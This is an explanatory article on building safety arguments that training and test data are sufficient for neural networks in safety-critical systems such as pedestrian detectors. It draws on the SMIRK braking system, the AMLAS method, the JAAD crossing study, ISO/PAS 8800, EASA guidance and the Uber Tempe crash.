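# Arguing that training and test data are sufficient for safety-critical neural networks

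## What a claim of sufficient data says

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a general form with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers and feed it labelled data, such as camera images with a box drawn around every person. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels. Engineers build such networks for tasks where an error can injure or kill someone, such as finding pedestrians for braking systems, keeping aircraft on the centreline while they taxi, and looking for tumours in X-ray images.

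Before a dangerous machine goes into service, its makers commonly write a safety argument, a structured set of claims meant to show that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim rests on evidence or on further claims. The full document is often called a safety case or assurance case. The practice is older than machine learning. But unlike developers of ordinary software, developers of a neural network must also give reasons to believe that their training and test data were good enough.

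### Examples in place of written requirements

In conventional safety-related software, engineers start with the requirements for the whole system and refine them until a programmer can implement each one without guessing. In DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, high-level requirements state what the design must do, and low-level requirements state how to implement it, often in pseudo-code or formulae. A reviewer can trace the low-level requirements back to the high-level ones and see when a requirement has not been refined or implemented.

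Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that in a trained network the training data take the place of the low-level requirements. Their fictional example is a drone that must detect its own landing on rough ground. Engineers can write the high-level requirement, which is to decide from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and airspeed whether the drone is in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The recorded landings, rather than a written specification, determine which readings count as "landing". A very smooth touchdown on wet ground, with stray reflections in the altimeter, may give almost the same readings as flight. If the recordings lack certain ground or weather, Banks and Ashmore suggest that the operator may have to restrict the drone's use until someone collects more data.

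This looseness is also what makes the method attractive, because nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this advantage in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a widely used assurance method from the University of York, but point out that the looseness becomes a serious problem for rare events, which include accidents. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that it also affects everyday engineering, because unit tests and modular design both start from a specification, and learned perception modules have none.

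A missing example therefore works much like a missing requirement. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, searched a driving simulator for situations where an automatic braking system failed, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly for some small children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. A reviewer would not have found the problem with children by reading the detector's code, because the code contains no rules about children or adults.

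### A braking system for an empty road

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, is a convenient running example because its developers published the requirements, the data and the whole safety argument. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it to run in a simulator, and in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* they warn against ever putting it in a real car. A radar reports an object ahead. When the time to collision drops below four seconds (about 78 metres at 70 km/h), a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects the image if it differs too much from the training images. If the detection passes this check and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes at full power.

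The system's operating domain, or operational design domain (ODD), is the stated conditions (places, weather, light, speeds, road users) in which it is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately very small, covering only a rural single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

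Bennaceur and colleagues use an older formula from requirements engineering that shows why the domain matters. With D for the assumptions about the domain, S for the specified behaviour of the system and R for the requirement, the engineer wants

D, S ⊨ R

which reads: given D and S, R follows. A failure in extreme fog may mean that D was too loose and the domain needs a tighter boundary. A failure on a child in clear weather, inside the domain, counts against the system.

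Borg and colleagues set limits for two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres.

They divided their images by the job each set had to do.

| Set | Job | Contents in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fit the network | Roughly 110,000 images: three adult figures, a few empty roads and cylinders |
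| Development set | Choose between versions and settings | 27,843 more images of the same kind; then 139,526 images of two other adults, spheres and cones |
| Test set | Measure the finished network | 208,884 images: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids |

Hawkins and colleagues, who call the test set verification data, say that developers should never see it. A developer who knows of a particular failure can always find a version of the network that avoids it, but that version may still fail on similar cases. Engineers from a company that had not helped build SMIRK's network ran the final test.

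Missing training data is only partly like a missing requirement, as the result for children shows. The training set contained no children, yet the complete detector found 99.4% of the test-set children within 80 metres. Beyond 80 metres, outside the operating domain, it missed 24% of them. Software with no code for a case usually doesn't handle it sensibly, but a network always produces some output, which may well be right. When the training data has no examples of a case, the network's behaviour is unspecified, and the developers have to find out what it is.

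### Claims, evidence and doubts

In a safety argument, a claim is a statement about the system, for instance that SMIRK's detector stays under its 7% limit. Evidence is an established fact that bears directly on a claim, such as the number of missed pedestrians in the test images. Context specifies the operating domain, camera and network version that the claim refers to. Someone must also justify the reasoning from evidence to claim, because the number of misses on certain images does not by itself show how the detector will perform on the road.

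*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the term "defeater" for a recorded objection to a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to search actively for defeaters, since people who write a case for their own product tend to notice what confirms it. Doubts can come from weak evidence, an untreated hazard or the author's personal bias, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. An obvious defeater for SMIRK is that three simulated figures may not represent pedestrians in general.

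One approach measures confidence in an argument by counting the doubts about it, called defeaters, and how many have been resolved. An argument with five defeaters, three of them resolved, scores 3|5. But nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains. The count also depends on how hard people looked for doubts. Listing the doubts is still useful, because whoever signs the argument must either resolve each one or openly accept it.

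### Two claims about data

"The data are sufficient" can mean that the training data are enough for a network to learn the required behaviour, or that the test data are enough to show that this particular network learned it. Writers often combine the two claims. Hawkins and colleagues place training, development and test data under a single top claim of sufficiency, although they give each set its own purpose. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, a page of assurance guidance, includes under that one heading both the requirement that the training data cover all operating scenarios and the requirement that performance not drop much on test data.

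SMIRK's test data exposed a gap in its training data. The developers set the detector's confidence threshold so that false detections stayed at 0.1% per image on data like the training data. On later images with cones and spheres, the rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, about four times the limit. The training data had included only one non-human shape, a cylinder. On the final test set, with cubes and pyramids, the rate was 0.21%, still too high. SMIRK met the limit only with the second network switched on, which raised the rate of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

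The same project could have produced the opposite case if the developers had tested only on the images of cones and spheres. Those images contained no children, so a detector that recognised every child could have scored the same as one that recognised none. The training might have been adequate for children, but the developers would have had no evidence of it.

A gap that training and test data share is worse, because the test results don't reveal it. The simulator's catalogue of figures has no girls and no female road workers, so neither appears in any of SMIRK's data sets. Borg and colleagues took their list of pedestrians in the operating domain from the same catalogue, so comparing the data with the list showed nothing missing.

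When a failure is frequent and easy to reproduce, passing a good test is nearly enough evidence, however the network learned. But no test covers every combination of conditions, and a test may include only a handful of samples of a rare event, or none. In those cases, developers need another reason to expect the network to behave well, and the make-up of the training data is one of the few they have. It is a weak reason on its own, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that data cannot guarantee a safe network. They ask that the data make one possible.

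### Test samples as draws from the conditions of use

Suppose a detector misses 3 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test. The usual formulas for generalizing from that count to future driving assume that the test samples were drawn at random from the situations the system will meet in use, and that the draws did not depend on one another.

Video breaks the first condition because neighbouring frames are not independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) studied networks that detect cars in laser-scanner data. It tested whether a filter tuned in one setting (such as clear weather, short distance or one dataset) still kept false detections under a limit in another. In nuScenes, one of the two datasets, the annotated frames of a recording are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same spot. When Patel and Jung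 treated every frame as an independent sample, 168 of their 240 tests gave a definite answer. When they counted each continuous recording in the same data as one sample, only 5 tests did. The validation part of nuScenes holds 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, and each test on rain used about ten recordings.

The same way of counting shrinks SMIRK's test set. Its 208,884 images come from ten-per-second video of 1,848 scripted walks, all performed by the same three figures. The images provide a good deal of information about whether the detector copes with different distances and angles, but a sample of only three for whether it copes with different-looking people.

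The second condition fails when the mix of situations differs. If the share of situations of type c is π_c and the failure rate in that type is A_c, the overall rate is the weighted sum

A = Σ π_c A_c

so a test result depends on the weights as well as on the detector. In one of Patel and Jung's comparisons, false detections made up 9% of accepted detections in clear weather and 17% in rain (averages over frames). Rain accounted for about 18% of the daytime frames, which gives roughly 10% overall. In a place where half the driving is in rain, the same detector with the same filter would come out at 13%. A developer can avoid the weights by showing that the limit holds in every type of situation separately, but only if the rain in the recordings resembles the rain in operation.

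Testers sometimes deliberately choose a mix of test conditions that differs from the mix in real use. Hawkins and colleagues want the test set to push the network to breaking point, with realistic but unlikely combinations such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they happen. SMIRK's images follow a grid in which pedestrians cross at one, two, three and four metres per second equally often, which no real population does. The average result on such a set doesn't directly estimate performance on a road, so a developer who wants both to find failures and to estimate their frequency may need two test sets.

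The assumption can fail in two other ways. The test set may contain near-copies of training images, so the network is tested on what it has already learned. SMIRK's developers guarded against a version of this by never splitting a video sequence between the data for fitting and the data for setting the threshold. Conditions may also change after the data is collected, with a new camera, country or season.

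### Failures per image, per encounter, per mile

A failure rate is hard to interpret without its unit. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) compare two sample claims from an earlier template for safety arguments. One is that an automated car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template gave no argument connecting the two claims.

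SMIRK's 7% limit applies to misses per image, but one missed image does not cause a crash, so the danger depends on how misses are distributed over time. At ten images a second, failing to detect a pedestrian for half a second takes five misses in a row, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres. If misses were independent, a 7% rate would produce five in a row from a given starting image with probability 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. If each miss had a lasting cause, such as a coat the network does not recognise, the same 7% rate could mean that the network never detects 7 pedestrians in every 100.

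SMIRK's misses clustered at the edge of the picture, where people stepping into the road first appear. In the final test, before the second network filtered anything, the detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres. It also missed 165 among the 1,031 images in which the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture, so these are very probably the same misses. The miss rate was 16% for those images, more than twice the limit, but averaged 0.18% over all images within 50 metres.

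Borg and colleagues did set a requirement for sequences of five consecutive images. In at least 99% of them, the detector must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. However, they compared their results with a limit that lets 3% of sequences have more than one miss, while the written requirement allows 1%. The complete system, with its second network, had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it met the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

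Salay and colleagues relate errors on images to crashes per mile by breaking the crash rate into three factors: how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the network then makes a run of errors that could cause a crash, and how often that run ends in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 1,000 miles, the detector fails for long enough in one such encounter in 1,000, and half of those failures end in a collision. That gives one collision in two million miles, or one in 40,000 hours at an average of 50 miles per hour. Testing the detector measures only the second factor, and only if the test counts encounters rather than images. Estimating the first requires knowledge of traffic, and the third depends on brakes, speed and what the pedestrian does.

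## Writing requirements for data and arguing that they are met

Engineers work in steps from a safety requirement, such as a limit on collisions per mile, to data requirements, such as which images to collect. At each step, they need a reason to believe that meeting the narrower requirement is enough to meet the wider one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the AMLAS method, works through these steps for a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs.

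### From a stop sign to a dataset

Safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs it will pass in that distance. Dividing the first number by the second gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera films each sign in many frames, the engineers can then work out how many frames the detector must find it in, and from how far away, for the car to stop without braking hard. The resulting safety requirement is that the detector find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two more requirements keep false detections below 1% per frame and position errors below 1.2 metres.

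The next step turns these into something that network developers can measure. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. The network must reach this score across a table of conditions covering rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden signs and damaged signs. Data requirements come next, and one is that the images represent every viable combination of conditions in the table. The table has 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), including impossible ones.

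The developers then write three documents about the data. A justification report explains why data that meet the requirements should make it possible to train a safe network. A data generation log records how they collected, cleaned and supplemented the images, and what problems came up. The validation results show whether the data meet each requirement and where the samples differ from the real environment. A dataset can pass every check and still be inadequate if the requirements are too weak. The justification report has to address that possibility, and it usually relies on expert judgement.

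Paterson and colleagues sort the data requirements under four properties:

- Relevance means that the data belong to the operating domain and to the sensors the system will use. In the example, all road signs in the images must be signs found on UK roads.
- Completeness means that the data include every kind of situation that matters for safety, such as the combinations of weather, light and damage above.
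- Accuracy means that the labels agree with the scene. Each box must contain the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it.
- Balance means that classes appear in suitable proportions. The example asks for equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code.

The images in the invented dataset come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that the UK does not use. This satisfies the requirement as written, but the dataset would still lack any British sign not found on German roads. It has too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merge them into one class. This balances the classes, but the requirement asked for equal numbers of each sign, and the detector can no longer tell the merged signs apart. That is probably harmless for stopping at junctions, but someone should say so in the justification report. The dataset also has few images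 of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, tried the method on real data. Their self-driving car operates on UK roads in daylight and variable weather, and it must stop when a pedestrian is using a crossing. They trained a detector on JAAD, a public dataset of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, and checked the dataset against requirements derived from the safety requirement.

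| Requirement on the detector | Requirement on the data | What JAAD contained |
|---|---|---|
| Find pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away | Images from a sufficient range of distances, up to the distance at which the car must decide | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car |
| Miss an object in no more than one frame in five | A correct label on every pedestrian | No account of how anyone checked the labels |
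| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10% larger than necessary | No account of how anyone checked the boxes |
| Work in every situation in the operating domain | A sufficient range of weather, light, pedestrians and partly hidden people | Rain, snow, children and some partly hidden people, but no fog, no sunset and nobody running |
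| Work despite defined component failures | Images showing the effects of failures, such as a scratched lens | None |

JAAD also failed on relevance. It has no pelican crossings, a common British type with push-button lights. Gauerhof and colleagues found no people with disabilities and no variety of skin colour. They also found nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, which they thought a serious omission for the British climate. They concluded that a public dataset such as JAAD was not sufficient for their scenario, though it could still help developers refine their requirements.

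The detector's errors are consistent with the lack of distant pedestrians in the data. Gauerhof and colleagues used the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of permitted false detections per image. It was 8% for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are typically farther away. This does not prove that the gap in the data caused the misses, since small figures are harder for any detector.

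In images with snow, the rate for the smallest visible pedestrians was 39%, better than the 47% for all weather. But JAAD only shows snow on the ground, so a developer who ticked off "snow" in a list of conditions would have recorded good performance in falling snow without any data on it.

It is also doubtful whether JAAD met one of the few requirements it was judged to pass. Gauerhof and colleagues asked that the images match those from the car's own camera, because lenses differ in distortion, corner darkening and colour fringing. They accepted JAAD because its cameras had a compatible resolution, but that doesn't show that the lenses match. Later in the same article, they note that the JAAD videos came from consumer cameras rather than the sensors normally used in autonomous vehicles.

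### Longer lists in standards and law

Standards bodies and regulators have drawn up their own lists of data requirements. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any system fault. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) names nine dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects in its 2024 *Concept Paper*. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) makes data quality a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk.

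| Question about the data | York (AMLAS) | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they belong to the intended use? | Relevance | – | Collection within the operating domain | Relevant |
| Do they include every situation that matters? | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness | As complete as possible |
| Do situations appear as often as in operation? | – | Representativeness | Representativeness | Sufficiently representative |
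| Do classes appear in suitable proportions? | Balance | – | Removal of unwanted bias | Examination for bias |
| Do data and labels match reality? | Accuracy | Accuracy, correctness | Accuracy, correctness | As free of errors as possible |
| Are the test data separate? | Independent verification | Independence | Independence | – |
| Are the data free of corruption? | – | Integrity | Protection from corruption | – |
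| Are they still up to date? | – | Temporality | – | – |
| Can someone trace them to their source? | Data generation log | Traceability | Traceability | Record of origin |
| Can someone check the claims objectively? | Validation results | Verifiability | Verification at every step | – |

A dash means that the list has no separate entry for the question. The longer lists mostly add properties of the record, such as where an image came from and whether anyone can repeat the processing. York's method covers many of these properties through its documents. The larger difference is between balance and representativeness, because a dataset with equal numbers of every road sign cannot also match the proportions found on the road.

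"Independence" can also mean different things in different documents. According to EASA, a test set for a safety-related application should share no data points with the training and validation data. Neighbouring frames of a video are different data points, so a developer could split a video between the sets and still meet that condition. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 treats such a split as a violation of independence.

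EASA's paper has seven objectives for data management. Developers should identify their sources and collect data that fit the operating domain, check the labels, define how they will prepare the data, document the cleaning, document any conversion of raw data into calculated inputs, divide the data into three independent sets, and verify the data throughout. The paper also suggests methods, including statistical tests of distribution and techniques from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. Developers often create new requirements while working on the data, and EASA wants them to report these to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system. Under such a rule, the team that merged the wildlife signs would have to report the merger to those engineers.

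The concept paper is preparatory guidance and does not yet bind aircraft makers. In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the notice contains general guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

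Article 10 is already law, but its duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 10 also requires providers to identify gaps in their data and work out how to address them, much as a safety argument records what is missing. The Act applies to cars and aircraft only through their own EU approval rules, so the maker of a pedestrian detector for a car has no direct duty under Article 10.

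### What public datasets document

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm checked the publications behind well-known datasets and tools for evidence of the ISO/PAS 8800 properties. They marked a property as explicit if the publication documented a mechanism or a versioned file that fitted the property's definition, partial if it gave some support, and not evidenced otherwise.

Four of the entries (KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X) were collections of real driving data. All four had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability because they had calibrated sensors, documented formats and published evaluation code. None had explicit evidence of accuracy, completeness, representativeness, independence or temporality. Their publications describe the data as diverse or high-quality but don't give measured label error rates or targets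 for which situations to include. KITTI had partial evidence of independence, and the other three had none.

The review assessed only documents, so a dataset with a poor mark may still be good. The pattern arises because researchers published these datasets to compare algorithms, which requires everyone to use the same files and scoring. A safety argument depends more on the other properties, and a developer who uses a public dataset has to supply the evidence for them.

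### Where the numbers come from

Requirements with numbers are easier to check than JAAD's "sufficient range". Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements with test cases. One is that training and validation data for labelling every pixel of a scene must comprise at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 annotated images passes, but a set of 9,000 fails, as does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. Another is that pedestrian data must include annotated samples in which no more than 70% of the person is hidden, so a sample with 70.0% hidden passes and one with 70.1% hidden fails.

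The checks are precise, but Abbaspour and colleagues do not derive either number. They ask reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating domain but do not show how. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 10,000 images in under six minutes, so a developer could pass with images from one street on one afternoon, as long as all of them were annotated.

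The 70% occlusion limit could even do harm. It excludes a sample of someone almost hidden behind a parked van but allows a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible. In the JAAD experiment, the miss rate for pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall rose from 8% when they were fully visible to 26% when more than three quarters of the body was hidden. If such heavily hidden pedestrians occur in the operating domain, the limit excludes some of the cases where the detector most needs examples and tests. A developer might have a good reason for the limit, for instance that a radar covers these pedestrians or that annotators cannot label them reliably, but would have to state it in the argument.

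A number that comes from physics is easier to defend, because other people can check it. Gauerhof and colleagues calculated a braking distance of 50 metres from a speed of 60 km/h and a deceleration of 20 km/h per second. On those assumptions, the car takes three seconds to stop and averages 30 km/h, so it travels 25 metres. Without braking, it would travel 50 metres in that time. The larger figure errs on the safe side, and one could defend it as leaving the system a second and a half to react, but they gave it as the braking distance. Their requirement for images of distant pedestrians depends on this figure.

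The required amount and mix of data cannot be calculated from a performance requirement. Traffic figures and braking distances can support a rule that the detector find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but no formula turns that 95% into a number of images with heavy rain. Developers can choose a number from experience, test whether the trained network performs well enough in rain, and revise the number as needed.

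### Weak points in the argument

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adopts a method from earlier work on safety arguments. Developers look for doubt separately in an argument's assertions about its context, its evidence and the inference from evidence to claim. For each assertion, they should give grounds for believing it, list the remaining doubts and explain why those doubts are tolerable.

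Burton and Herd use a network that recognises pedestrians as their worked example. They see a severe problem in the claim that developers have defined the possible inputs well enough, because nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. Data requirements have the same weakness, since a list of pedestrian types cannot include a type that nobody thought of. Burton and Herd suggest restricting the system's environment, continuing to collect observations after release, and requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not.

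They do not work through the claim about data in the same detail, but the argument for the crossing detector has weaknesses of all three kinds. The context includes the assumption that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, which Gauerhof and colleagues made to keep the scenario simple. If this is false, a dataset could meet every requirement and contain nobody stepping off the kerb elsewhere. The evidence that the cameras match is weak because it concerns only resolution. The inference is the least certain part, because a network trained on JAAD might not find pedestrians reliably even if JAAD had met all fourteen data requirements.

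More data of the same kind helps with only some of these doubts. Burton and Herd use a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Its lower levels cover random variation and the width of a confidence interval. Its higher levels cover doubts about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and then about whether anyone understands how the events arise. Another million frames from the streets in JAAD would give a more exact miss rate for those streets, but would not help show whether the data is relevant to British crossings.

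Both York studies propose filling gaps in the data with synthetic images. Labelling errors become less likely because the simulator sets each pedestrian's position, but the developers then have to argue that simulated fog affects the network as real fog does. They could instead exclude fog from the operating domain, as Burton and Herd's advice to restrict the environment would suggest. The car would then have to detect fog and either hand control to the driver or stop safely, and the developers would need evidence that it can.

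## Data requirements derived from triggering conditions

Most lists of difficult driving conditions include fog because everyone knows that it hides people. A less familiar condition gets into the data requirements only if someone works out that it could make the system fail. Car makers use ISO 21448 (2022) to look for such conditions. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that a system causes even though nothing in it has broken.

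### Harm without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a programming error, and engineers who follow it resolve every error they find. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and explains why this approach does not suit perception. If the requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre, intensive testing will always turn up some violations. Engineers can make violations rarer but cannot rule them out.

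Engineers call a weakness of this kind a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scene that sets off the weakness and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. The radar works well on a straight road but detects a slower car ahead on a bend late, even though it has no fault.

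ISO 21448 divides all scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers aim to make areas 2 and 3 as small as possible. They shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, and area 3 by discovering the scenarios in it. Discovered scenarios move into area 2, where developers can deal with them. Developers cannot count the scenarios left in area 3, but they can estimate the number from how often new ones turn up.

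Area 3 often reflects a gap in the data. *PCICF* (2025), which describes a method for classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the standard in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard. The person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

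The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. The system changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as something standing still or travelling along the next lane. It recognised the collision course only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision.

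The system never classified her as a pedestrian because, in the NTSB's words, its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet she was inside the operating domain. Uber allowed tests at night, on that road, at up to 45 mph, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Accident statistics would not have revealed the hazard, since ten years of records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian killed or injured. A visit to the site might have, because the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and four signs telling people not to cross there. The city counted 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of the road over 24 hours that June, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

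An analyst who had listed "person crosses away from a crosswalk" could have required recordings of people doing so at night, some of them pushing bicycles. The recordings would have had to be continuous, because separate images do not show the changing classification that created the danger. Data alone would not have been enough, because the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions was a design decision, which Uber changed after the crash.

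The NTSB also found that the safety operator would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road, but she was streaming a television show. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This claim concerns one scenario that Uber by then knew in detail, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of behaviour that the designers had not considered.

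### Low sun behind a pedestrian in dark clothing

Developers can turn a triggering condition into a data requirement in six steps. They list the weaknesses of the sensor and the network, find conditions that expose them, describe each condition by measurable attributes, set the amounts of data, set a pass criterion, and trace the result back to the hazard. For example, SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, has an operating domain with the sun overhead. Suppose its developers want to extend the domain to clear evenings.

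The search for triggering conditions starts with the system's weaknesses. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness, so a low sun may wash out part of the image. Light scattered in the lens reduces contrast elsewhere. The detector was trained on pedestrians lit from above and may not recognise a backlit one that appears as a dark outline. Even when the detector finds the pedestrian, SMIRK's second network might reject an image with heavy glare as too different from the training images. Glare does not affect the radar, but the car brakes only if the camera confirms a pedestrian.

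Analysts can find triggering conditions in several ways. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guidewords such as "no", "less" or "wrong" to each property of the system or its data. "Less contrast" leads to dark clothing, and "more light from ahead" leads to a low sun. In a fault tree, they work backwards from the accident. For SMIRK, the car may fail to brake because the radar detects nothing, the detector misses the pedestrian, or a later check rejects the detection. Low sun can contribute to either of the last two failures. Incident reports, such as the NTSB's, and recordings from cars in use add conditions that the analysts missed.

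Abbaspour and colleagues point out in their work on dataset safety that each method has its own weaknesses. HAZOP depends on the judgement of the experts taking part, and a fault tree starts from a hazard that someone has already identified. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through possible failures one at a time, can miss interactions between them, such as a low sun combined with dark clothing.

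The developers must then check whether a suspected condition affects performance. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes how to do this with a grid of simulated tests. Engineers measure performance under normal conditions, add the suspected condition at various strengths, and find where performance changes. For SMIRK, they could lower the simulated sun in steps. If misses become more frequent below 15 degrees, that angle becomes the upper end of the range. The ranges in this table are illustrative.

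| Attribute | Range | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 0 to 15 degrees | Calculate from place, date and time |
| Horizontal angle between sun and pedestrian, seen from the camera | 0 to 20 degrees | Calculate from the car's heading and the pedestrian's position |
| Direct sunlight | No cloud in front of the sun | Light sensor |
| Clothing | Reflects less than 10% of light | Measure the garments |
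| Distance | Continuous recording from 80 down to 35 metres | Radar |

The attributes replace the phrase "behind the pedestrian", which is misleading. Seen from a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the head of a 1.7-metre adult 50 metres away is only about half a degree above the horizon. The sun can be behind that person only around sunrise or sunset, but glare can hide the person when the sun is much higher. A collection team that took the phrase literally would record only a few minutes each day and miss most of the dangerous period.

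The developers have to find how much training data they need by trial, adding data until the results on separate low-sun images are good enough or stop improving.

To claim at 95% confidence that the system misses at most 1% of pedestrians in this condition, the developers need a test set of at least 299 independent encounters without a miss. A system that misses exactly 1% would pass this test slightly less than 5% of the time. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995 such encounters. If the developers also use low-sun data to choose the detector's confidence threshold, they need separate encounters for that. Patel and Jung require at least 299 samples to select a threshold for a 1% target and another 368 to test it, splitting the permitted error in the test between an upper and a lower limit.

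Each approach to a pedestrian counts once, however many images the camera takes. Around the equinox in northern England, the sun takes about an hour and three quarters to sink from 15 degrees to the horizon. A crew staging an encounter every five minutes would manage about 20 in an evening, so 300 would take about 15 clear evenings. Encounters staged on one road with one actor in a black coat would be far from independent.

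The pass criterion has to define what counts as a miss. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 27 metres, and a delay of half a second adds almost 10. An encounter could therefore pass if the complete system starts to brake at least 37 metres from the pedestrian. Testing the detector alone would not reveal cases where the second network rejects a correct detection.

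The requirements must also limit false detections, because a low sun casts long shadows that a camera system may mistake for obstacles. A system can easily meet a limit on one kind of error by making more of the other. Patel and Jung limited wrong detections to 1% of accepted car detections, averaged over frames. When a confidence threshold carried over from another condition met that limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the car's planning software would not have received the rest.

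The 1% miss rate must come from the acceptable risk for the whole car. Werling and colleagues complain that, for self-driving cars, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the overall limit down into limits for components but is vague about how. A simple estimate multiplies the miss rate under a condition by how often the condition occurs. If one encounter in 500 involves a low sun and dark clothing, a 1% miss rate in those encounters adds two misses per 100,000 encounters overall.

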